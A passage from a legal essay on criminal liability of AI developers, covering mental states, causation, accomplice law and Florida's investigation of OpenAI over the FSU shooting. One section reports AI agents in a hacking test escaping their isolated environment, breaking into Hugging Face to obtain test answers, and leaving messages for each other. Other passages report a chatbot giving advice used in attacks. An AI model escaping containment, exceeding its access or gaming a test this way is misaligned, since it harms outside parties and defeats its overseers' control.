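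The release engineer could be guilty too if she had the authority to hold the release, because Burger wrote in *Park* that responsibility need not stop with a single employee. If her manager would have shipped the model without her, she could argue that she was powerless. She might still be the easiest person to convict, because there is proof that she knew about the warning.

### Who gets charged

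A state could therefore convict the engineer without charging the executives who set the deadline. The company might encourage this by handing over her emails and describing her as a rogue employee. The doctrine does not prevent this, since Frankfurter left the decision of whom to charge to prosecutors' good sense.

Past cases show no consistent pattern in which managers are held liable. At Film Recovery, the foreman received the same 25-year sentence as the president, while a former vice president in Utah avoided trial because three extradition requests failed. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, prosecutors convicted the mine's security chief, a superintendent and a division president as well as Blankenship. In *Park*, the government charged the president and called the Baltimore vice president, who was much closer to the rodent problem, as a witness. The doctrine can make it easier to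 charge senior people because they cannot avoid liability by staying uninformed. A legislature could go further and limit the offense to those with the final say over a release.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media and search services, identifies in advance some of the people who could be criminally liable. When the regulator, Ofcom, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for answering. If the company commits an offense by failing to comply, and the named manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it, she is also guilty. The company cannot pick a junior employee, because the Act defines a senior manager as someone with a significant role in running the relevant activities.

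The Act also makes it a crime for a company to disobey certain Ofcom orders about children's safety without a reasonable excuse. An officer who consented to this, connived at it or allowed it through neglect is guilty too, and can go to prison for up to two years. Managers get clearer warning from these offenses than from the American doctrine, because the regulator must first make a specific demand. But under an AI law with only such offenses, no one at the developer would be guilty over the bus-station attack unless a regulator had ordered the company to act beforehand.

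## What the developer must have known, and what must have caused the harm

To convict anyone at the developer of manslaughter over the bus-station attack, a prosecutor must prove that the person had a guilty state of mind and that the release caused the deaths. The testers' memo helps to prove the state of mind. Causation is harder to prove because the user chose to shoot.

### Four mental states

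The Model Penal Code ranks four mental states, and many states' criminal laws use the same or similar terms. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces the definitions. The table applies them to an executive who approved the release and gives the homicide offense that each mental state would support under the Code.

| Mental state | What the prosecutor must prove about the executive | Homicide offense |
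|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wanted someone to die | Murder |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that the release would cause a death | Murder |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, in gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Manslaughter, or murder if she showed extreme indifference to human life |
| Criminal negligence | She should have noticed such a risk, and her failure to do so was a gross departure from reasonable care | Negligent homicide |

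Proof of a higher mental state also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no mental state, the Code normally requires at least recklessness, so a legislature that wants to punish negligence must specify it.

Nobody at the developer wanted the attack, which rules out purpose. Whether the executive had knowledge depends on the crime, because the Code treats knowing a fact differently from knowing that a result will follow. If she read the memo, she knew that the model sometimes gave advice on attacks, but she was not practically certain that anyone would die. A statute against knowingly releasing a model that gives such advice would therefore be much easier to enforce against her than a murder statute.

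Recklessness fits the memo best. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, compares two cases about ignored warnings. In the first, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire that began in a Pinto's fuel tank. They argued that executives had known about the tank's design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted the company.

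In the second case, *People v. Knoller* (2007), Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbor in the hallway of their apartment building. Knoller had been warned repeatedly about the dogs, which had threatened or attacked people and other animals, or been out of control, about 30 times. She still walked them through the building without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge because he thought a murder conviction required her to have known that a death was highly probable. The California Supreme Court disagreed and held that she only had to be aware that she was endangering someone's life.

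Just Security infers that a developer would probably be at risk only if it ignored repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and refused to adopt feasible, widely recognized safeguards. That may overstate what a manslaughter charge requires. Knoller's appeal was about murder, the more serious crime, and Ford's acquittal does not bind other juries. The Code's definition of recklessness does not mention repetition or imminence. One memo could be enough if it described the danger precisely and the executive read it, although a jury would find 30 warnings more convincing.

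To prove criminal negligence against an executive who never opened the memo, the state would have to show that leaving such memos unread was a gross departure from reasonable care. The state is more likely to show this if the company had no other way of learning about dangerous test results.

The Code allows strict liability for "violations", its lowest category of offense, and for offenses in other statutes if the legislature plainly intended it. Even then, a conviction without proof of fault counts only as a violation, which carries a fine but no prison sentence. If releasing a model that ever gives advice on attacks were a strict liability offense, every developer would probably be guilty, since safeguards let some requests for such advice through.

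### A thousand harmful answers a year

Recklessness is difficult to apply to AI developers because they know far more about how their systems fail on average than about any single user. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose users send the model one million dangerous requests a year and its safeguards let through 0.1 percent of them, so that it gives 1,000 harmful answers. If one in 200 of those answers leads to a fatal attack that would not otherwise have happened, the developer should expect five such attacks a year, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent. Yet the chance that any particular dangerous request leads to an attack is only 1 in 200,000.

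An executive who had seen this calculation would be practically certain that the release would cause a death. The Code's definition of knowledge, read literally, would make her guilty of murder. But a car maker can also predict that some of the cars it sells next year will kill people, and prosecutors do not charge it with murder for selling them. Even in the Pinto case, prosecutors charged reckless homicide. A court would probably treat the developer's case as recklessness too, because it could then consider whether the risk was worth taking.

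Whether the risk is "substantial" depends on how a court measures it. The defense would cite the 1 in 200,000 figure, and the prosecution would cite the five expected attacks. The prosecution's reading is better because the Code refers to the risk that a result will follow from the defendant's conduct, and the executive's conduct was a single decision to release the model to everyone.

The problem with counting the total is that a larger developer can rank as the greater risk even though its safeguards are much better. A small rival's safeguards might let through 10 percent of dangerous requests, a failure rate 100 times higher, but if it receives only 1,000 such requests a year, it gives 100 harmful answers. The chance of at least one attack is then about 39 percent, which is lower than the larger developer's.

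Asking whether the risk was justified can correct for this, because the model's benefits also grow with its number of users. The defense would weigh the five attacks against everything the model does for people in a year. The prosecutor would compare the release with what the company could have done instead. Suppose a two-week delay would have cut the failure rate to 0.01 percent, and so the expected attacks from 5 a year to 0.5. The company would then have to explain why releasing two weeks earlier justified an expected 4.5 extra attacks a year. The prosecutor's comparison is fairer, because the company had options other than releasing the model with the fault or abandoning it. If the only fix was a filter that also refused tens of thousands of legitimate questions from nurses, novelists and security guards, the release would be easier to justify.

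The prosecutor must also show that the developer's conduct was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act. That would be difficult if every comparable developer accepted a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

The share of harmful answers that lead to an attack is the most important number in the example and the hardest to find out. A developer can measure how often its model gives harmful answers, but it rarely learns what users do with them. If one harmful answer in 10,000 led to an attack, rather than one in 200, the chance of an attack in a given year would fall from near certainty to about 10 percent. Real executives would have to make decisions with estimates that vary at least that much.

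### When a test result becomes evidence

If a crime requires the developer to know that its model gives dangerous answers, the law can reward companies for not testing their models, or for keeping their findings vague and unwritten. Suppose one developer tests its model thoroughly, publishes a failure rate of 0.1 percent and releases it. Another releases, without testing, a model that fails 1 percent of the time. The first developer has published the evidence against itself, while the second may have a defense even though its model fails ten times as often.

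The rule against willful blindness provides a partial answer. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it does not exist. This rule could cover an executive who cancels a test because she expects bad results, but not one who sincerely believes the model's safety training worked, even if she has little reason to believe it.

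Recklessness and negligence cover more of these cases. A developer that skips testing can still be aware of a substantial risk, especially if its competitors have published alarming results about similar models. Criminal negligence doesn't require awareness, only a gross departure from reasonable care, and a failure to test can itself be that departure. But negligence usually supports only lighter charges.

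A legislature could also require developers to test. The Code does not punish a failure to act unless the statute defining the offense says so or another law imposes a duty to act. A statutory duty to test would therefore make skipping the tests an offense in itself, whatever the developer knew. But the law would have to specify which tests were adequate, or a developer could comply by running easy ones.

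Another option is to bar prosecutors from using a test result to prove knowledge if the developer promptly reported it to a regulator. If reporting alone were enough, though, a company could report a serious danger, release the model anyway and be harder to convict than if it had kept quiet. A better rule would protect the company only if it also fixed the problem or delayed the release. Together with a duty to test, this would remove most of the advantage of ignorance.

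Test records can also help the defense. Just Security advises companies that a demonstrable commitment to assessing risks is their best protection. A developer that found a problem, measured it and reduced it can deny recklessness much more credibly than one with no records. The real danger is for a company that finds a problem and does nothing about it, as in the bus-station case.

### Did the release cause the deaths?

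Causation has two parts. Factual cause usually means that the deaths would not have happened without the defendant's act. Proximate cause, sometimes called legal cause, means that the act is connected closely enough to the deaths that it is fair to blame the defendant.

The defense would say that the user had already decided to attack and could have worked out the busiest hours from a timetable. If he chose the hour because the chatbot recommended it, the prosecutor's best reply is that the two people he killed might have lived had it refused to answer, even if he would have killed others on a different evening. The advice about the gun is weaker evidence of causation, since he might have brought a similar one anyway.

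The lawyers could also disagree about which act to examine. If the developer had never released the model, the chatbot could not have answered. But if the alleged wrong was releasing the model without a fix, the question is whether a fixed model would have refused. In the invented example, the fix stops nine harmful answers out of ten. A jury might conclude that there was a 90 percent chance it would have stopped this one, which could leave a reasonable doubt. The prosecutor could put the user's questions to a fixed model, but this would not settle whether it would have refused at the time because, as Just Security notes, models often respond differently to the same input.

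Proximate cause is the greater obstacle. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for a death when someone else freely and deliberately chose to kill. In the Camp Fire, Film Recovery Systems and Knoller cases, the deaths resulted from a worn hook, a vat of cyanide and a dog, none of which can make a free choice in the legal sense.

The rule has limits. A death can have more than one legal cause, so the user's murder conviction would not automatically clear the developer. Many courts also ask whether the later crime was foreseeable, and the testers had predicted this kind of crime in their memo. Still, a prosecutor would be asking the court to extend manslaughter well beyond the usual cases. When one person helps another commit a crime, prosecutors normally charge the helper as an accomplice, which requires proof that she intended to assist.

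A state could avoid most of these problems by charging reckless endangerment, the crime of recklessly putting others in danger of death or serious injury. The prosecutor would have to prove that the release created the danger and that the executive consciously disregarded it, but not that the chatbot's advice led to anyone's death. However, the Code makes reckless endangerment only a misdemeanor.

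### When no human commits the crime

Some AI systems can now do serious harm without a criminal user. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials, and the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were running on its models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

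Causation is simpler here than in the bus-station case because no human criminal came between OpenAI's test and the break-in. Under one of Gabriel Hallevy's models of criminal liability, as Kingston describes it, an AI program is an innocent agent, like an animal that attacks on its owner's command, and the person behind it is liable. But nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face.

The required mental state is hard to establish. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* pointed out that the statute requires intent. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, said that OpenAI would be liable if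 a human employee had done the same thing, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. The rules that attribute an employee's guilt to a company require a guilty employee. OpenAI's staff intended the models to hack, but only inside the test.

A case based on recklessness would be harder to decide. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended but described several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent access the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down. It restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight,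 some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to a warning published in May, in a paper on the same hacking test by researchers from several universities and AI companies, including OpenAI. In the paper's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 210 break-ins, but 90 did not count because it had exploited a weakness other than the assigned one. The post concludes that OpenAI itself had said such behavior could happen. This is an example of the testing problem, since the company's own research has become evidence that it could foresee the break-in.

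The defense would have good answers. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about before restarting the tests, and the agents then escaped through one that nobody had known about. It is also much less alarming for agents to find weaknesses they were not assigned to find inside a test than to attack another company. And according to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of messages the agents had been leaving for one another. Each warning had reached somebody at the company, but perhaps no one person knew the whole risk. In states that follow the Model Penal Code, a court would probably not attribute the on-call staff's knowledge to the company for a serious felony.

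A law against recklessly releasing a dangerous model would not have covered most of this incident. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never planned to release. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in the United Kingdom's 1990 hacking statute and raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can do real cyber harm should be an offense. Such an offense would also have to apply to testing to cover cases like this one.

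Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company would not take legal action, eNCA reported, but that decision does not bind prosecutors. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The next developer in this position will find it harder to say it could not have foreseen a break-in, especially since Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during similar tests.

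### Uber and Cruise

Prosecutors have already had to decide whom to charge when a self-driving car hurts someone. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Uber had designed the system not to brake in such an emergency and relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Vasquez was looking down and turned back to the road about one second before the impact.

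The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Just Security treats the decision as a sign that creators of autonomous technology are hard to prosecute unless they clearly foresaw or ignored a danger. That may be right, but her letter gives no reasons, so the weakness in the case could have been Uber's state of mind, causation or something else.

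Vasquez faced the charges alone. Prosecutors first accused her of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. He made the argument from aggregate risk, saying it was "not a question of if but when" a crash would happen.

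The NTSB's findings partly support him. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its drivers, and its failure to address their tendency to trust the automation too much. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The NTSB does not decide guilt, but its findings are the kind of evidence a prosecutor could have used to argue that Uber was reckless. Prosecutors instead convicted Vasquez, the person closest to the crash, and an AI company's release engineer might worry about the same outcome.

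Cruise, another self-driving company, had no backup drivers in its cars to blame. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to federal regulators the next day left out the dragging. Its employees had tried to show the regulators a video that morning, but technical trouble kept the crucial part from playing. They sent a copy later that day, but the company never corrected the report.

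Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with filing a false record to influence an investigation. In November 2024 the company signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. Because the charge concerned only the report, prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone at Cruise had foreseen the dragging or that the company's choices had caused the woman's injuries.

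## Helping another person's crime: Florida's investigation of OpenAI

A person who deliberately helps someone commit murder is guilty of murder too. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is using this rule, called accomplice liability, to investigate whether OpenAI is criminally liable for the mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU), because the accused gunman had asked its chatbot, ChatGPT, for advice. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a crime would have failed without the accomplice's help, so they would avoid the hardest question about causation in the bus-station case. But they must prove that the accomplice intended the crime, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI did.

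### The shooting and the chat logs

On April 17, 2025, a gunman opened fire near the student union on FSU's Tallahassee campus. He killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded five or six others, depending on the report. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, the same day. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon, according to Schneider (2026) in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*. Ikner denies the charges, which are two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. His trial has been postponed from October 2026 to June 2027, according to Chaney (2026) in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

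News4JAX's *1 year after FSU shooting records reveal suspects ChatGPT messages* (2026) cites prosecutors' records showing that Ikner exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, some of them about his personal struggles. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reported that just over 200 AI messages were in evidence against him by April 2026. Uthmeier said Ikner had asked which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed later in a civil case, alleges that he also asked how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun minutes before the shooting.

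### The investigation and the subpoenas

Uthmeier was already conducting a civil inquiry into OpenAI when he announced the criminal investigation on April 21, 2026. He said "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He also admitted he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable, and called the case "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). Uthmeier had been appointed to his post and was running for election that November.

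Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution sent OpenAI subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents. According to the state Attorney General's Office, the prosecutors demanded the company's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, on cooperating with police, and on reporting past, present or future crimes. These demands covered March 1, 2024 to April 17, 2026, and OpenAI had to give the date of any policy change. The prosecutors also asked for everything the company had said publicly about the shooting.

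The subpoenas also demanded organizational charts naming executives, directors, department heads and senior managers, and a list of every employee working on ChatGPT. OpenAI had to supply these for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These demands suggest that prosecutors want to identify individuals as well as investigate the company. Uthmeier told reporters that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

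But a chart of who was in charge of safety doesn't show what that person knew. The published list contains no request for test results, internal warnings or records of any employee reviewing Ikner's account. Those documents would be much better evidence of a guilty mind, and prosecutors will probably need them to charge anyone.

OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. She also said the company had contacted law enforcement about the account after the shooting and was still cooperating.

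### The civil suit and the injunction request

On June 1, 2026, Uthmeier sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court of Highlands County. Four of the suit's ten counts rely on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair business practices. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant in all of them except the fraud count. The shooting takes up only a few paragraphs of the 83-page complaint, which is mostly about children's use of ChatGPT, the chatbot's errors and OpenAI's claims about safety.

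The state has to prove much less in this suit than it would in a murder case. It can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the business-practices law, and "willful" includes cases where the defendant merely should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The Florida Attorney General's Office says ChatGPT "aided and abetted" murders, but none of the ten counts is for aiding and abetting.

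The allegations against Altman are more relevant to a possible prosecution. The state says he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review, although OpenAI's scientists had urged precautions. Proving this might help prosecutors show recklessness, but they would still have to connect the inadequate review to the danger that ChatGPT would help a gunman.

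Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported that the defendants moved the case to federal court but a federal judge sent it back. On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. The order would apply while the case continued, and would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported that the motion also targets the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations.

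Much of the state's evidence for the injunction concerns AI agents rather than advice to gunmen. It includes the break-in at Hugging Face and attempted hacks of U.S. government websites. The state's lawyers also cited OpenAI's public support for regulation, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the same two main demands. A prosecutor could not obtain such an injunction just by charging the company with a crime.

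By early December 2026, Florida had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI or anyone who worked there, and no ruling on the injunction had become public. On June 1, the Florida Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the criminal investigation was continuing.

### The theory, premise by premise

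Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime that someone then commits or attempts. Such a person is a "principal in the first degree", and a court can punish her as if she had committed the crime herself. To convict OpenAI of murder under this section, prosecutors would need to establish four things:

1. The gunman committed murder.
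2. ChatGPT's answers aided or counseled him.
3. The answers were OpenAI's own acts.
4. OpenAI intended the murder to happen.

The murder should be the easiest part to prove. Prosecutors would not have to wait for Ikner's conviction, because they could prove the killings in OpenAI's own trial. They might still prefer to wait, because if the state declared that ChatGPT had helped plan the shooting, Ikner's lawyers could use that to argue against a death sentence.

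Whether the answers were aid or counsel is a closer question. OpenAI's point that the information was public is weaker than it sounds, because a lookout is an accomplice even if the burglar could have watched the street himself. Ordinary facts can also be criminal help, as when a bank employee gives a robber the alarm code. But the answers must have provided real help. The complaint quotes one answer that named Friday evenings as a busy time at the student union, but the shooting took place on a Thursday just before lunch. Other answers in the logs may match the attack more closely.

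Treating ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's acts is harder, because Florida attributes employees' acts to their company and no employee wrote the answers. Prosecutors could instead argue that OpenAI acted by releasing ChatGPT, but they would then have to show that someone involved in the release wanted to help with a murder that Ikner may not yet have been planning.

Intent is the biggest obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI. Florida's courts require it, though neither Uthmeier's public account of the law nor the text of section 777.011 mentions it. The state's standard jury instruction says an accomplice must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", and must have done or said something that was meant to help or encourage the crime and actually did. In *Staten v. State* (1988), a case about a getaway driver, the Florida Supreme Court held that a helper must intend the crime.

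Prosecutors would also face procedural hurdles. Florida's constitution requires a grand jury to approve a charge of first-degree murder. The Office of Statewide Prosecution can bring only certain kinds of cases, which generally must involve more than one of the state's judicial circuits. OpenAI could argue that a shooting on one campus does not qualify. If a court agreed, the local prosecutor might have to bring the charge.

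### Would a person in ChatGPT's place be guilty?

Whether a person who gave Ikner the same answers as ChatGPT would be guilty of murder depends on what that person knew and wanted. A gun-shop clerk who explained to Ikner how a handgun worked, and knew nothing else about him, would have committed no crime. In comparing ChatGPT to a person, Uthmeier assumes that anyone who gave those answers would be guilty.

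Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against a friend who had read all 13,000 messages. He would have seen the questions about notoriety, guns and crowds together, and a jury could infer that he understood the plan. If he kept helping after that, the jury could also infer that he wanted the plan to succeed. If he said he had never taken the questions seriously, jurors who believed him would have to acquit.

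ChatGPT had access to many of the same messages as the imagined friend, because it has been able to draw on users' past conversations since 2024. But the law does not recognize a chatbot as having intentions, and nobody has shown that any OpenAI employee read Ikner's messages before the attack. The comparison combines the software's access to the messages with the guilt of a person who understood those messages. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in a woman's lawsuit over the shooting that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

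Even an employee who had read the messages might not be an accomplice. Before a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI's systems flagged the future attacker's account, and staff were worried enough to consider alerting the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Michigan Public described. The company decided not to alert them but banned the account months before the shooting, and the attacker opened another. OpenAI's staff apparently knew far more about that user than about Ikner. Their decision not to call the police could be evidence of recklessness, but it is very different from wanting the user to kill someone.

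### What the U.S. Supreme Court requires of a helper

Three recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions make it hard to treat a company as an accomplice merely because criminals use its product. All three interpret federal law, so they do not bind Florida courts on section 777.011. Florida judges could still find the reasoning persuasive, since Florida's rule also requires intent.

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Justus Rosemond had taken part in a marijuana sale during which someone fired a gun, and prosecutors charged him with using a gun in a drug crime or helping someone else do so. The Supreme Court held that a helper must intend the whole crime, including the use of a gun, so Rosemond could be guilty only if he knew about the gun early enough to walk away. It added that a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its full extent, does intend it. But it declined to decide the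 case of a gun dealer who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". OpenAI is in a better position than that dealer unless someone there knew about Ikner.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) was a civil suit by the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. They argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by hosting its posts and recommending them to users, despite knowing for years that it was on their platforms. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the companies had treated the group like any other user and that failing to remove it did not amount to consciously taking part in its attack.

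Florida's facts are stronger than those in *Taamneh* in two ways. Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, whereas the family in *Taamneh* did not allege that the attacker had used the platforms to plan the shooting. ChatGPT also composed its own answers, while the platforms passed on other people's posts. These differences make the help more direct, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted Ikner to succeed.

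The most recent decision, *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), was also a civil case, but the Court applied the federal test for criminal accomplices. Mexico had sued American gun companies for supplying dealers who, it said, illegally sold weapons to traffickers for drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that an accomplice must take part in a crime and want to bring it about. Knowing that some dealers broke the law, and doing too little to stop them, was not enough. An executive who knows that ChatGPT sometimes helps violent users, and could do more to prevent it, is in a similar position.

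A criminal case shows what could make a company an accomplice. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a drug wholesaler had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than any honest practice could use. The authorities had warned the company that its customers included doctors who broke the law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with the doctor because it had known what he was doing and encouraged the sales. An AI developer might face similar liability if its staff learned that a particular customer was planning attacks and kept helping him because he paid well.

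### The First Amendment defense

If Florida charged OpenAI, the company would probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. It might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from some liability. The free-speech argument is already part of the private lawsuits over the shooting. A victim's widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

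In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. It held that a state cannot punish people for advocating violence unless the advocacy is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. But the decision fits speeches better than instructions, and OpenAI itself says ChatGPT did not advocate anything.

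Speech that is part of a crime, like a kidnapper's ransom note, has no such protection. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the First Amendment does not protect speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the closest precedent about instructions for murder. A contract killer followed a manual called *Hit Man* when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse in Maryland. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin. The Fourth Circuit appeals court let the case go to trial, but Paladin settled before a jury decided it.

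The precedent would help Florida less than its facts suggest. For the purposes of the free-speech argument, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and that it had helped this killer. OpenAI has conceded neither. The judges also warned that the First Amendment might not allow liability for publishing information merely because the publisher knew, or could foresee, that someone might misuse it. The case was also a civil one, decided by a court outside the federal circuit that covers Florida.

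The First Amendment defense would therefore matter little to a charge of aiding murder. The charge would fail under Florida's own law unless prosecutors could prove that OpenAI intended the killings, and if they could, the First Amendment would not protect the company. The defense matters more against a charge based on recklessness.

Courts have also not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression, and OpenAI could argue the same about its decisions on how ChatGPT should answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether such choices are still expression if a company leaves them to an AI system. Users also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever supplies it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a civil suit over a teenager's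 suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to rule, at an early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. Her decision does not bind other judges.

### Manslaughter by culpable negligence

Florida's best alternative to an accomplice charge is probably manslaughter by culpable negligence. Despite its name, culpable negligence is close to recklessness. The state's jury instruction describes it as reckless disregard for human life and requires conduct that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. An individual convicted of manslaughter can receive up to 15 years in prison.

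The charge fits Uthmeier's description of the case better than murder does. He said people should be held accountable if they knew "this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and put profit first, which describes recklessness rather than intent. Prosecutors could also base the charge on the decision to release ChatGPT with weak safeguards.

Causation is the weak point because someone else deliberately fired the gun, but that does not always prevent a conviction. After Ethan Crumbley murdered four students at a Michigan high school in 2021, prosecutors charged his parents with involuntary manslaughter. The parents had given him access to the gun, and on the morning of the shooting they left him at school after staff showed them his violent drawings. A Michigan appeals court allowed the trials because a jury could find that the shooting was foreseeable, and juries convicted both parents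 in 2024.

Words alone can also be enough for a conviction. Massachusetts courts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for telling her boyfriend to get back into a truck that was filling with poisonous gas, and they rejected her free-speech defense. But Carter and the Crumbleys each knew the person involved well. The Crumbleys had been warned about their son, and Carter was in contact with her boyfriend as the danger unfolded. OpenAI's managers, as far as is known, were aware only in general terms that some users might be violent. A Florida court would have to extend the law considerably to treat the two situations alike.

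OpenAI's claim that its answers were publicly available would also matter more here than in an accomplice case. If Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere in a few minutes, jurors might doubt that ChatGPT's answers caused anyone's death. The company made a related argument in October, when it asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting. It said that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

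Florida's closest equivalent to reckless endangerment is the misdemeanor of exposing another person to injury through culpable negligence. Prosecutors normally have one year to charge it, and for the people at FSU that day, the year ended four days before Uthmeier announced his investigation. Causing an injury through culpable negligence is a more serious offense with a two-year limit, so the state has until April 2027 to charge it over the people who survived. Manslaughter has no time limit, so prosecutors can keep looking for a document that shows what OpenAI's managers knew. Uthmeier has also proposed a new criminal law for AI developers.

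## Writing a new crime for AI developers: the Florida and Tennessee proposals

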